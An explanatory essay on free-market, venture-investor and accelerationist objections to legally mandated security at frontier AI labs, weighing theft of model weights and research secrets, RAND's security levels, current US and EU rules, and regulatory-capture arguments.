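# Free-Market and Accelerationist Opposition to Mandated Security at AI Labs

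## What it would mean to require security at an AI lab

A security mandate is a legal duty on a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models) to protect its models, research secrets or facilities to a set standard, with penalties for failure. Some policy researchers, lawmakers and AI company leaders want governments to impose such a duty, mainly to prevent theft by foreign states, above all China. Venture investors, libertarian and free-market think tanks, and accelerationists (who want developers to build AI as fast as possible and outside central control) mostly oppose it. They expect security rules to entrench the largest developers, slow research and give the state control of the technology. Some also argue that companies don't need a law to make them guard their most valuable property.

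How much force those objections have depends on what a law would protect, against whom, and by what means.

### What a thief can take

A trained AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well, and anyone who copies the file can run the model without paying to train it. Helen Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, put the file for a leading model at several terabytes, which makes it hard but not impossible to smuggle out of a company's network. Toner heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

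Stealing a model is attractive because models cost far more to train than to run. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the nonprofit research organization RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Besides the weights, a thief needs only chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure the weights fit into, which it may be possible to work out from the weights themselves.

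A thief also escapes the company's supervision, because a company can refuse dangerous requests and close accounts only when it runs the model itself. RAND counted one certain case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked irreversibly, citing press accounts of Meta's language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Open-weight models can't be stolen in this way, because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download.

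*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a RAND sequel to the 2024 report, defines research secrets as the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power that language models needed to reach a given level of performance. A thief who steals weights has one working model at once, while one who steals a training method still needs enough chips, data and engineers but can then apply the method to every later model. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgments of their answers. A rival who had obtained it before publication could have used it to make all its own models more useful.

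Secrets are also harder to protect than weights. A lab can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but a research idea is in code, chat messages, slides and people's heads. Experts at RAND's workshop said that an overheard phone call could leak even an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

Toner listed three recent thefts from the AI industry. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took details of how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of economic espionage over files that mostly concerned Google's AI chips. According to the indictment, Ding had pasted source files into a note-taking app and exported them as PDFs. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading labs. None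 of the three thefts involved the weights of a frontier model. This is weak evidence that weights are safe, since national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top-level state operations they knew of never became public. But it means the case for protecting weights by law is based more on forecasts than on known thefts.

Distillation is easier than either kind of theft. A developer asks a rival's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which copies some of the rival model's abilities without access to its weights. In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported distillation attempts. Anthropic traced some 16 million exchanges, made through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese firms (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax), and Google described an attack of 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare. A White House memo in April warned that the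 resulting products appear to match the originals on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, Defense One (2026) reported. Toner is more cautious, arguing that distillation can shorten some stages of development, mainly by supplying training data, but cannot reproduce a whole model, and that public information does not show how much it has helped Chinese labs.

The distiller uses the model as a customer, in breach of the terms of service, so guards and locked server rooms don't help. The lab has to spot suspicious accounts, and Toner groups distillation with other misuse by customers, such as planning cyberattacks or running scams. The company keeps its weights and can cut the offender off, though it will sometimes block innocent users. RAND's 2024 list of 38 ways to attack a lab includes distillation because RAND counted mimicry of weights as well as theft. A lawmaker who borrowed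 that list would need to decide whether labs had to monitor their customers as well as protect their servers.

### RAND's five security levels

No lab can be secure against everyone, so a useful standard has to specify which attackers a lab should be able to stop. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, sorted attackers into five grades by the resources behind a single operation, and described the protection needed against each grade. Most later proposals about lab security use the resulting scale, SL1 to SL5.

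| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources behind one operation | Examples of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
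| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | Insider-threat program; staff reach weights only through software that resists copying |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers of security |
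| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus infrastructure built over decades | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use |

Each level includes everything below it. RAND is less confident about the highest level, SL5, which it considered unattainable in 2024. It says systems at the first four levels would "likely" thwart their attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

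The step from SL3 to SL4 matters most for a mandate. The attacker at SL4 has ten times the budget, along with legal cover and the power to intercept communications, and the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 operations of this grade a year. A lab at SL3 would be well defended by commercial standards but still exposed to routine state espionage, the threat that advocates of mandates talk about most.

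RAND said its benchmarks were not a complete standard or a compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed over details at SL3. On SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A legislature that required SL4 by statute would be mandating a level of security on which specialists still disagree.

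A requirement would also need to specify which assets it covers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a parallel five-level scale for research secrets, and they note that a lab might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its secrets at level 2. In their view, a lab could probably meet level 3 and still operate as a recognizable company, while levels 4 and 5 would reshape how people work and may require government help.

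### Why people proposed mandates

RAND's 2024 report discusses policymakers engaging with companies "whether through regulation or voluntary commitments", but it does not recommend a law or settle which models deserve protection. Advocates of mandates still drew much of their material from its findings. RAND judged that securing future models would take much more investment than companies were on track to make, that defenses against the strongest attackers might take around five years to develop, and that companies might not start without prompting. It also listed urgent measures that frontier labs had not yet fully carried out, most of them feasible within about a year.

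Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew a much stronger conclusion the same year in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the work of human experts, perhaps as early as 2027. Because AGI could do AI research itself, he argued, a state that stole its weights at that moment could wipe out any American lead. He thought research secrets mattered even sooner. He estimated that they were worth a tenfold to hundredfold increase in computing power, while American export controls on chips raised Chinese labs' computing costs by perhaps a factor of three. On those figures, leaks would more than cancel the effect of the controls.

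Aschenbrenner argues that a commons problem keeps the labs from fixing this themselves. A lab that accepts a 10 percent slowdown for the sake of security loses ground to its rivals, even if the country would gain from every lab doing the same. Economists would call the damage from a theft partly an externality, because some of it falls on people other than the firm whose choice caused it. Aschenbrenner thought private companies could probably cope with ordinary economic espionage, and pointed to trading firms that keep secrets a competitor could learn in an hour's conversation. But against an all-out Chinese effort, he thought only a government could vet staff intensively, threaten leakers with prison and guard data centers like military bases. One unnamed security expert had estimated that even a private crash program would probably fail if stealing the weights were China's first priority,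 and that reducing the chance of theft below 10 percent would more or less require a government project.

Some of these steps are stronger than others. The commons argument does not depend on AGI arriving by any particular date, and it is the part that supports a legal duty rather than just good advice. The claim about secrets is weaker because it assumes that Chinese labs would stall without American ideas. Toner, who also wants stronger protection, told the Senate that Chinese AI scientists are "genuinely innovative" and that it would be a mistake to make policy as if their progress came only from theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that DeepSeek matched leading American models on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the computing power, at least partly through algorithmic innovation. Better security cannot keep a rival from inventing something independently. The estimate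 about a Chinese operation also comes from only one anonymous person.

Aschenbrenner also complained that security at AI labs was probably worse than at a defense contractor making bolts. Federal contracts require American firms that handle sensitive but unclassified defense information to follow a list of security requirements, NIST SP 800-171, and the Defense Department has a certification program, CMMC, to check that they do. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes the NIST list and looks ahead to the top tier of CMMC, so the government already requires of ordinary suppliers some of what SL3 would require of a frontier lab. SL5 calls for protection equivalent to that of top-secret compartmented information.

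The comparison is weaker on the business side. A contractor has chosen the government as a customer and can build the cost of security into its price. A frontier lab earns much of its money from the public over the internet, and in 2024 RAND considered it infeasible to protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers.

Not everyone who takes the threat seriously makes a mandate a priority. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what the field should do first. The participants agreed that labs face threats from states that no company can meet alone. Yet their top two priorities were a national strategy to deter theft and better sharing of information about threats, and a legal duty to meet a security standard was not among the ten items they ranked most important.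 Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI labs, and they disclose that the company could profit from several of the recommendations.

### Four kinds of government action

A law can require labs to disclose their security practices but let them choose their level of protection. Toner described transparency requirements for frontier AI as a "minimal, light-touch approach" supported by experts with widely differing politics. A detailed public account of a lab's defenses would help attackers, so a law might direct the sensitive parts to a government agency, or to an independent auditor who works inside the company under a confidentiality agreement.

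A binding standard goes further and sets what the protection must achieve. It can be a broad principle, such as adequate security, or a specific rule, such as a list of controls. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares the two. Specific rules are more predictable for companies and easier to enforce than principles, but they go out of date sooner and encourage box-ticking. For frontier AI, the paper recommends starting mostly with principles, under close oversight, and moving toward rules as regulators build expertise. One of its stated assumptions, which many free-market critics would dispute, is that developers' incentives do not match the public interest.

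Governments can also attach security conditions to something a company wants, such as a federal contract or permission to export. These conditions bind only companies that seek the benefit, so a lab that doesn't sell to the Pentagon can ignore Pentagon contract terms. But conditions on access to a large enough market are hard to refuse.

Under direct state custody, the government itself guards or holds the weights. Aschenbrenner's proposal comes close to this. It calls for sealed data centers protected like military bases, constant testing by the National Security Agency, and security-cleared researchers working in secure government-style facilities.

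An objection that is strong against one of these measures may barely apply to another. State control, in which the government steers what a company builds, releases or sells, is an obvious concern under custody but a remote one under a disclosure law. The fear that compliance costs will favor incumbents, the few largest developers already in the market, applies mainly to detailed binding standards. Regulatory capture, in which firms steer a regulator so that its rules serve them, is a separate danger from state control and nearly its opposite.

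### The rules so far

Most risk management at AI companies was still voluntary in early 2026, though the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) noted that a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law. These are the main measures that touch on security.

| Date | Measure | What it asks about security | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | US Executive Order 14110 | Developers of the largest models report to the government how they protect their weights | Revoked January 2025 |
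| January 2025 | US export rule on chips and weights (AI Diffusion Rule) | License to send the most advanced models' weights abroad; security conditions on some foreign storage | Unenforced since May 2025; no formal repeal as of May 2026 |
| July 2025 | EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Signatories set a security goal and protect models to match it | Voluntary, but backed by a binding duty in the EU's AI Act |
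| September 2025 | California SB 53 | Large developers publish a safety framework, including how they secure unreleased weights, and follow it | In force since January 2026 |
| December 2025 | New York RAISE Act | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | Takes effect January 2027 |
| July 2026 | Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect January 2027 |

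President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required developers above a computing threshold to disclose their protections but set no minimum standard for them. President Trump revoked it on taking office. The June 2026 order on AI security set up only a voluntary framework and explicitly disclaimed any mandatory licensing, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

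The export rule created the first American export control on model weights. It also set security conditions for storing certain advanced models in countries where the risk of diversion was higher, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explained. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would drop the rule and publish a formal rescission later. The department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation", which Kharon, a compliance-research firm, read as siding with industry critics. Some lawyers treated the rule as already rescinded, as the title of Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* suggests.

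But Commerce did not formally rescind the export rule. It sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, decided that Commerce's announcement that it would not enforce the export rule was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the export rule remained legally in effect. Even if fully enforced, it would have governed weights leaving the country, so a lab that kept its weights in California would not have had to guard them any better.

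Europe comes closest to a binding standard. Since August 2025, Article 55 of the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act set August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could begin fining them. The code of practice is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025, but a company that refuses the code must still meet the Article 55 duty in some other way. In the terms Schuett and colleagues use, the duty is a principle rather than a rule, and the Act does not specify an attacker to defend against or a level on RAND's scale.

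The American state laws work mainly through disclosure. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026. California's law imposes civil penalties on a large developer that breaks its own published framework, but the company chooses the level of protection. A lab that promised SL2 in its framework, and kept to it, would have met its obligation to secure its model weights, even though RAND designed SL2 to stop a lone hacker with a budget of $10,000. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have imposed cybersecurity duties directly, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

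## What venture investors and accelerationists argue

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z, is the most prominent investor opposed to regulating AI developers, and it fought SB 1047. Its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, argue that large companies use safety rules to shut out start-ups. This is an objection to AI regulation in general and applies to lab security only by extension. Their second argument concerns lab security directly. They say that secrecy won't keep American AI from China, and that the United States would do better to develop the technology in the open.

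### Bootleggers and Baptists

In June 2023 a16z published Andreessen's essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, which borrowed a parable from the economics of regulation. "Baptists" supported Prohibition because they believed alcohol was ruining society, while "bootleggers" profited from the ban by selling illegal liquor. Andreessen sees a similar alliance behind AI regulation, in which people who sincerely fear the technology make the moral case and large AI companies gain protection from competition.

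Andreessen described the mechanism on a podcast (Confino, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'*). Lawyers and lobbyists for the affected companies help write the rules. Compliance then takes teams of lawyers, former officials and long checklists, which large companies can afford but start-ups can't. The big companies end up as a "government-protected cartel", safe from start-ups and open-source developers. He cited the Dodd-Frank Act as an example. Congress passed it after the 2008 financial crisis to deal with banks that were too big to fail, and those banks are now much larger.

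In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate to create an agency to license powerful AI systems, and other large developers soon called for regulation too. Andreessen found their enthusiasm suspicious because companies usually fight regulators. His firm declined to say which "big companies" he meant.

Andreessen also acknowledged that bootleggers use the Baptists as cover even when the Baptists are right, and that it isn't enough to attack people's motives without answering their arguments. A large lab's support for a security mandate gives lawmakers a reason to read the details closely, but it isn't evidence either way on whether China can steal the lab's weights.

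### Yandle and Stigler

The parable comes from the economist Bruce Yandle, who joined a federal price-stability council in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He expected to teach regulators some economics, but he recalled in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that many of them already knew it, and that industry representatives sometimes feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. He concluded that companies often want regulation because it protects them from competition and new technology. His example was Sunday closing laws. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, bootleggers gained a day without legal competition, and regulators found them easy to administer. The two groups didn't have to conspire or even like each other. Yandle called the theory "crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999).

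Yandle has applied it to AI in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*. He allowed that Altman might be sincere, but thought OpenAI would gain a first-mover advantage if it helped set the standards for everyone else. He worried most about regulation by permanent collaboration, in which companies and officials meet continuously and each firm learns what its competitors are developing. He wrote that traditional rules have their own problems, but let companies respond to the market within fixed limits.

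Schuett and colleagues recommend broad principles under close oversight, but on Yandle's reasoning, incumbents gain the most influence under such oversight. A fixed list of security controls would give incumbents less to negotiate over, though attackers would find ways around it sooner.

The underlying theory of regulation goes back at least to 1971, when the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries usually acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. Only the state can lawfully coerce people, and an industry with enough political power will try to use that coercion. Stigler thought it would usually ask the state to keep out new rivals rather than pay a subsidy, because newcomers would share the subsidy. At the time, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938. Economists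 now call this pattern regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never used the phrase.

One of Stigler's cases resembles lab security because the official reason for the rule was national defense. The United States limited oil imports, supposedly to ensure domestic supplies in wartime, and the quotas cost Americans at least $5 billion a year. Stigler pointed out that a tariff would have served defense at a lower cost, since the Treasury would have kept the profits that went to the refiners. An industry can therefore use a national security argument to get a rule it wants for other reasons.

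The oil quotas also complicate Andreessen's story, because they favored small companies. The smallest refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they used each day, and the largest received 3.8 percent. Stigler explained that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, at least in industries with many firms. There are only a few frontier labs, so AI regulation may not favor small firms in the same way, but the quotas show that regulation doesn't always favor the biggest firms.

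Stigler also tested the theory on state weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s, which railroads had reason to support. The limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where rail hauls were long and trucks therefore competed less with trains, and where the roads were better. All three effects were statistically significant for four-wheel trucks. Railroads' interests helped explain the limits, but so did the damage heavy trucks could do to poor roads.

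For the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article, an essay in the economics publication ProMarket judged that he had overclaimed. The economist Sam Peltzman prefers a milder version, described on the blog Conversable Economist (2022), in which a rule can improve health or safety and still favor large firms. For example, drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, and established firms bear that cost more easily than small innovators. Dodd-Frank's compliance costs drove many smaller banks out of business.

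Peltzman's version of the theory of regulation is more useful to opponents of security mandates than Stigler's. With it, they can accept that theft is a real danger and that a mandate would reduce it, and still question whether the protection is worth the lost competition.

### Little Tech and the "OPEC of AI"

A year after the AI essay, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) turned the theory into a political program in *The Little Tech Agenda*. They called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups, which they named "Little Tech." They argued that dominant companies, once start-ups themselves, now seek laws that keep newcomers out. Their firm promised to support politicians who backed Little Tech and oppose those who didn't, regardless of their party or their positions on other issues.

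The agenda also makes a national security argument. The founders wrote that start-ups lead American technology, which strengthens the economy and the military, so policies that crush start-ups weaken the country. Like Aschenbrenner, they want to keep the United States ahead, but he fears that China will copy the leading lab's work, while they fear that the United States will stop producing new leaders. A security mandate could make copying harder but also make new leaders less likely to emerge.

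Later that month the two founders endorsed Donald Trump. Fortune reported that Andreessen warned President Biden's executive order on AI would create an "OPEC of AI", a cartel of a few large developers. He also said Biden officials had talked about classifying areas of mathematics, as the government once classified nuclear physics.

The OPEC warning was about AI regulation in general, and it applies poorly to the order's security provision, because a duty to report would not have kept anyone out of the market. Andreessen had also been much milder six months earlier, when he told the economist Tyler Cowen in Conversations with Tyler's *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism* (2024) that the order's direct commands were "quite benign". His main worry then was that the order invited some 15 agencies to claim authority over AI. The two statements are consistent if he thought those agencies would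 write the harmful rules later. On that reading, the OPEC warning was a forecast, and Trump revoked the order before anyone could test it.

### The March 2024 thread

A quarrel with another investor, Vinod Khosla, led Andreessen to comment on lab security. Khosla, whose firm put $50 million into OpenAI in 2019, was defending the company against a lawsuit by Elon Musk. Andreessen accused Khosla of lobbying to ban open-source AI, and Khosla asked whether Andreessen would have open-sourced the Manhattan Project. Confino (2024) recounted the exchange in *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*.

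On March 3, 2024, Andreessen answered by taking the comparison literally. He assumed, "for discussion", that AI in 2024 is like atomic technology in 1943 and that the danger is the Chinese Communist Party getting hold of it. OpenAI would then need strict security clearances, constant internal surveillance and hardened buildings with armed guards. He wrote that it instead had the security equivalent of "swiss cheese", and that a spy could bribe the cleaners to plug USB devices into laptops. He himself assumed that China had fully penetrated the American labs and was downloading all their research and code every night. *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that he then called it obvious that the government must nationalize OpenAI immediately.

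Andreessen, a libertarian-leaning investor, disavowed his apparent call for the state to take over an AI company. "Of course every part of this is absurd," he wrote in a reply to his own post. He wrote that AI is math, not a nuclear weapon, and that companies of every size and open-source communities should be free to work on it. He also said that governments should not nationalize AI companies, openly or in effect. Hetzner likewise reported that Andreessen didn't want the government to intervene and was mocking OpenAI's turn to closed development.

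Andreessen's thread was a reductio ad absurdum, in which he accepted his opponents' premise to draw an unacceptable conclusion from it. He argued that if advocates of closed models believe AI is like the atomic bomb, they should want the government to seize the labs. If they don't want that, they should stop using the bomb as a reason to keep models closed.

It is less clear whether Andreessen also took back what he had said about security. "Every part" would seem to cover it, but the reductio only works if security at the labs is poor, because a lab already guarded like Los Alamos would give no reason for nationalization. About five weeks earlier, he had also told Cowen seriously that software companies are "very easily penetrated" and given the same example of cleaners with a USB stick. So he probably does believe that the labs are easy to rob. However, he gave no evidence for the nightly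 downloads, and the thread shouldn't count as proof that China has the labs' models. Musk agreed that a state could easily steal OpenAI's work, but didn't say that one had.

The weakest step in the thread is from poor security to nationalization, and Khosla didn't accept it. He agreed that the leading labs needed much better protection and wrote that national help with cybersecurity should be "given and required" for the most advanced AI, but he also said that AI development should not slow down. A venture investor was thus proposing a security mandate, with government help, for companies that would stay private. Labs could improve their security a good deal without matching a military base, as the middle levels of RAND's scales show.

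### The case against secrecy

The thread ridiculed one argument for closed models but made little case for open ones. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, makes a much fuller case for open models in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). He was responding to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards and possibly licenses for advanced models.

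Howard compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, which nobody can guarantee will never do harm. A regulator who requires that guarantee, he argues, has to limit the public to a restricted service. But a company that holds the full model can study it, retrain it and use it to build better ones, so power concentrates in the few companies that have one. Others who want power will then try to get a full model too, some by spending the roughly $100 million he thought it cost to train a leading one, and others through bribery, blackmail or theft. Large companies, governments and criminals end up with the strongest AI, while ordinary people get only the restricted version.

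Howard proposes supporting open-source models instead. He concedes that some people would misuse them but argues that most would use them to create and protect. Experts in computer security or biological weapons could also study the same models that attackers had.

This argument depends on the risk of theft, but that risk doesn't clearly favor openness. If the danger is that thieves will join a small elite, better security would reduce it, while publishing the weights would give thieves access without their having to steal anything. Howard answers that digital files are so easy to steal and copy that trying to control them is pointless. He supports this empirical claim mostly by pointing to methods thieves could use. He also thought regulators had time to wait, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1 percent. AI has advanced so much since 2023 that the forecast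 is no longer a good reason for delay.

His worry about concentration applies more to some security mandates than others. Most frontier labs already keep their weights secret for commercial reasons, so a duty to guard those weights better would take nothing from the public. But a developer cannot guard weights it has published, so a duty to protect every model above some capability level would ban open-weight models at that level, even if the law never mentioned them. A lawmaker could avoid this by applying the duty only to models that developers choose to keep closed, though China could then download the open ones for free.

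Accelerationists share Howard's fear of concentrated power but make it part of a much larger theory. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the AI hardware start-up Extropic, helped launch effective accelerationism (e/acc) in 2022 under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. The movement's founding notes describe technological and economic growth as continuing life's physical tendency to capture and use more energy. Verdon has also argued that the real danger from AI is control by a few companies or governments, and that spreading it widely keeps any one of them in check.

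The physics adds little support to the argument about security. Even if civilizations do tend to use more energy, a lab can't infer from that whether to publish its weights or lock them up. The claim about the balance of power doesn't depend on the physics, but it raises the same difficulty as Howard's essay. A model that is open to everyone is also open to the most powerful states, which have the most chips to run it on.

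Andreessen is close to this movement. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 listed Beff Jezos among its patron saints. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) described most of it as faith in technology and dislike of regulation. The newsletter essay *Is Marc Andreessen just flat-out dumb?* critically presented him as a model accelerationist.

In the conversation with Cowen, Andreessen added that openness makes software more secure. A company that hides its code also hides the flaws, and anyone who steals the code gets a complete guide to them. If the company publishes the code, many more people can find and fix the flaws, and a well-built program stays secure even when attackers have read it. Security engineers call relying on secret code for security "security through obscurity", usually as a criticism.

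This is a good argument for publishing security software, but it applies less well to model weights. Attackers read a program's code to find a way into the systems that run it, whereas the weights are themselves what a thief wants. Outside researchers can find flaws in an open-weight model, which is a real benefit, but the developer can't take back copies people have already downloaded.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a more practical case in a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that China is good at espionage, that a stolen model can fit on a thumb drive, and that most technology companies are nowhere near secure enough to prevent the theft. He concluded that closing American models would leave them in the hands of a few big companies and America's adversaries, while start-ups and universities went without. By Toner's figure, a leading model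 is now several terabytes, more than most thumb drives hold. In 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it published.

Horowitz makes much the same argument about secrecy. In a talk at Columbia Business School, he said that even the Manhattan Project couldn't keep spies out, and that clamping down on AI research would only slow American innovation. He thinks the United States competes best as an open society in which everybody can contribute. In its description of the talk in *Ben Horowitz: Why Open Source AI Will Determine America's Future* (2026), a16z says more bluntly that Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese nationals that keeping secrets "was always a delusion". That wording is the firm's, not a quotation from Horowitz. He sounded less certain in October 2025, when Fortune (2025) asked him which questions had no easy answers. He named the relationship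 with China first, and mentioned the many talented Chinese Americans and Chinese nationals in the United States.

The presence of Chinese employees isn't evidence that any of them are spies. Their presence also matters less for the security of model weights than for that of research secrets, which employees carry in their heads. The Manhattan Project comparison proves less than Horowitz suggests, because the United States still had the bomb four years before the Soviet Union, even though Soviet spies got into Los Alamos. Imperfect secrecy can be worth having if a lead of a few years, or even a few months, is valuable.

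### Are the labs already robbed, or will they protect themselves?

Opponents of mandates sometimes say that labs will guard their models anyway because the models are so valuable. That is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's description of China stealing from the labs every night, because if the labs are that exposed, the profit motive hasn't protected them.

Andreessen, Howard, Zuckerberg and Horowitz all say that theft is easy or that secrecy will fail. They oppose closed models because they don't think secrecy works. None of the people quoted here combines this view with the claim that the labs will solve the problem on their own. The contradiction is therefore between members of the coalition against mandates, and lawmakers who hear both claims are probably hearing them from different people.

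A person could hold weaker versions of both. Labs might have good reason to stop criminals and rival companies and still be unable to stop a determined state, which is roughly Aschenbrenner's view. But an opponent of mandates who took this position couldn't rely on labs' self-interest to stop Chinese espionage, and would have to argue that the government couldn't stop it either, or that stopping it would cost too much.

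### Financial interests and acceptable rules

The opponents' interests matter too, by the logic of bootleggers and Baptists. Andreessen Horowitz makes money when start-ups succeed. It led a funding round for the French open-weight developer Mistral in December 2023, the month before Andreessen praised the company to Cowen as one of the best in AI. Andreessen also sat on the board of Meta, then the leading American publisher of open-weight models. But the firm has also invested in OpenAI, so its interests are mixed.

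Other supporters of openness also stand to gain. Verdon sells AI hardware, and Zuckerberg wrote in his letter that Meta's business doesn't depend on selling access to models. The newsletter essay *AI is Oil, Not God* found commercial motives among the companies that signed a statement in favor of open-source AI. Dell, for example, sells machines that run open models, and software companies such as Box and Perplexity benefit when capable models become cheaper. Khosla, who argued for closed models, had a stake in OpenAI to protect.

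In a later essay, a16z used the parable against AI safety groups and their funders, saying that some funders gain from slowing competitors. The same reasoning applies to investors who gain from a lack of rules. Andreessen's 2023 caution applies in both cases, since a financial motive is a reason to check an argument but not to reject it.

These opponents accept some regulation. Andreessen told Cowen that governments should regulate uses of AI under existing law and leave the technology alone. A company with an AI-designed drug, for example, would still need approval from the Food and Drug Administration. His 2023 essay also called for governments and companies to work together to manage risks, according to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*. Howard goes further and supports rules for high-risk applications, liability for people who misuse AI, and information about how developers built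 their models. He would also require disclosure, and in some cases safety checks and audits, before anyone connected AI to sensitive infrastructure.

Most of these rules would do little about theft. American law can punish an American company that misuses a model, but it has little power over a foreign intelligence service running a stolen copy abroad. Howard's proposal to protect sensitive infrastructure is the main exception, because a well-defended laboratory or power grid is harder to attack whether the attacker bought, downloaded or stole the model. But it would not protect an American lead over China, which is what Aschenbrenner and Khosla most want to preserve.

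## What libertarian and free-market think tanks argue

Libertarian and free-market think tanks oppose many of the same rules as the investors, but they argue from a general theory of how governments should treat new technology. They include the Cato Institute, the R Street Institute, the Abundance Institute, the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, and the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), which publishes the blog Truth on the Market. Their filings and essays on AI are mostly about open-weight models, safety rules or licensing, and only a few passages deal with theft from a lab. Their general case is still relevant to security mandates, though some parts fit much better than others.

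### The case for waiting

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at R Street, starts from the presumption that developers may build without permission. In early 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked for advice on open-weight models. Thierer (2024), in *R Street Submits Regulatory Comments*, replied that the United States came to lead digital technology through trial and error, with engineers revising shared standards as they learned and lawmakers stepping in only after other approaches had failed.

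Thierer thought the greatest danger to American security would be a lack of powerful AI at home. He pointed out that in July 2023 Meta released what was then the largest open model, and less than two months later a state-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates released one 2.5 times larger. American rules would not have slowed the institute, and he warned that restricting only American developers could weaken the country. This argument is weaker against a security mandate than against a limit on what companies may build. A duty to protect model weights also binds only American labs, but its purpose is to keep those weights from foreign rivals who want them. The remaining concern is how much the duty would slow the labs.

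Chilson and Whitehair (2024), in *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration*, a filing for the Abundance Institute, call the market process the "base mechanism" for managing the risks of any technology. They argue that a regulator needs enough information to do better than the market alone before intervening. Nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model in advance, so they would regulate harmful uses and leave the model itself mostly alone.

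Chilson and Whitehair compare AI to electricity. Governments regulate power generation and transmission because those activities are dangerous and have unusual economics, but they don't restrict power plants to stop people from burning down their houses with bad home repairs. Other laws deal with bad repairs. Chilson and Whitehair would likewise limit regulation of models to the direct risks of developing them.

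The comparison leaves more room for a security mandate than they may have intended. A lab with poorly guarded weights is more like an unguarded power station than a house with bad wiring. They could answer that a stolen model does no harm until somebody uses it, but that user may be a foreign intelligence service beyond the reach of American courts. The argument about knowledge is also weaker here than elsewhere, because officials know more than lab engineers about foreign spies, though the engineers know their own systems better than any regulator.

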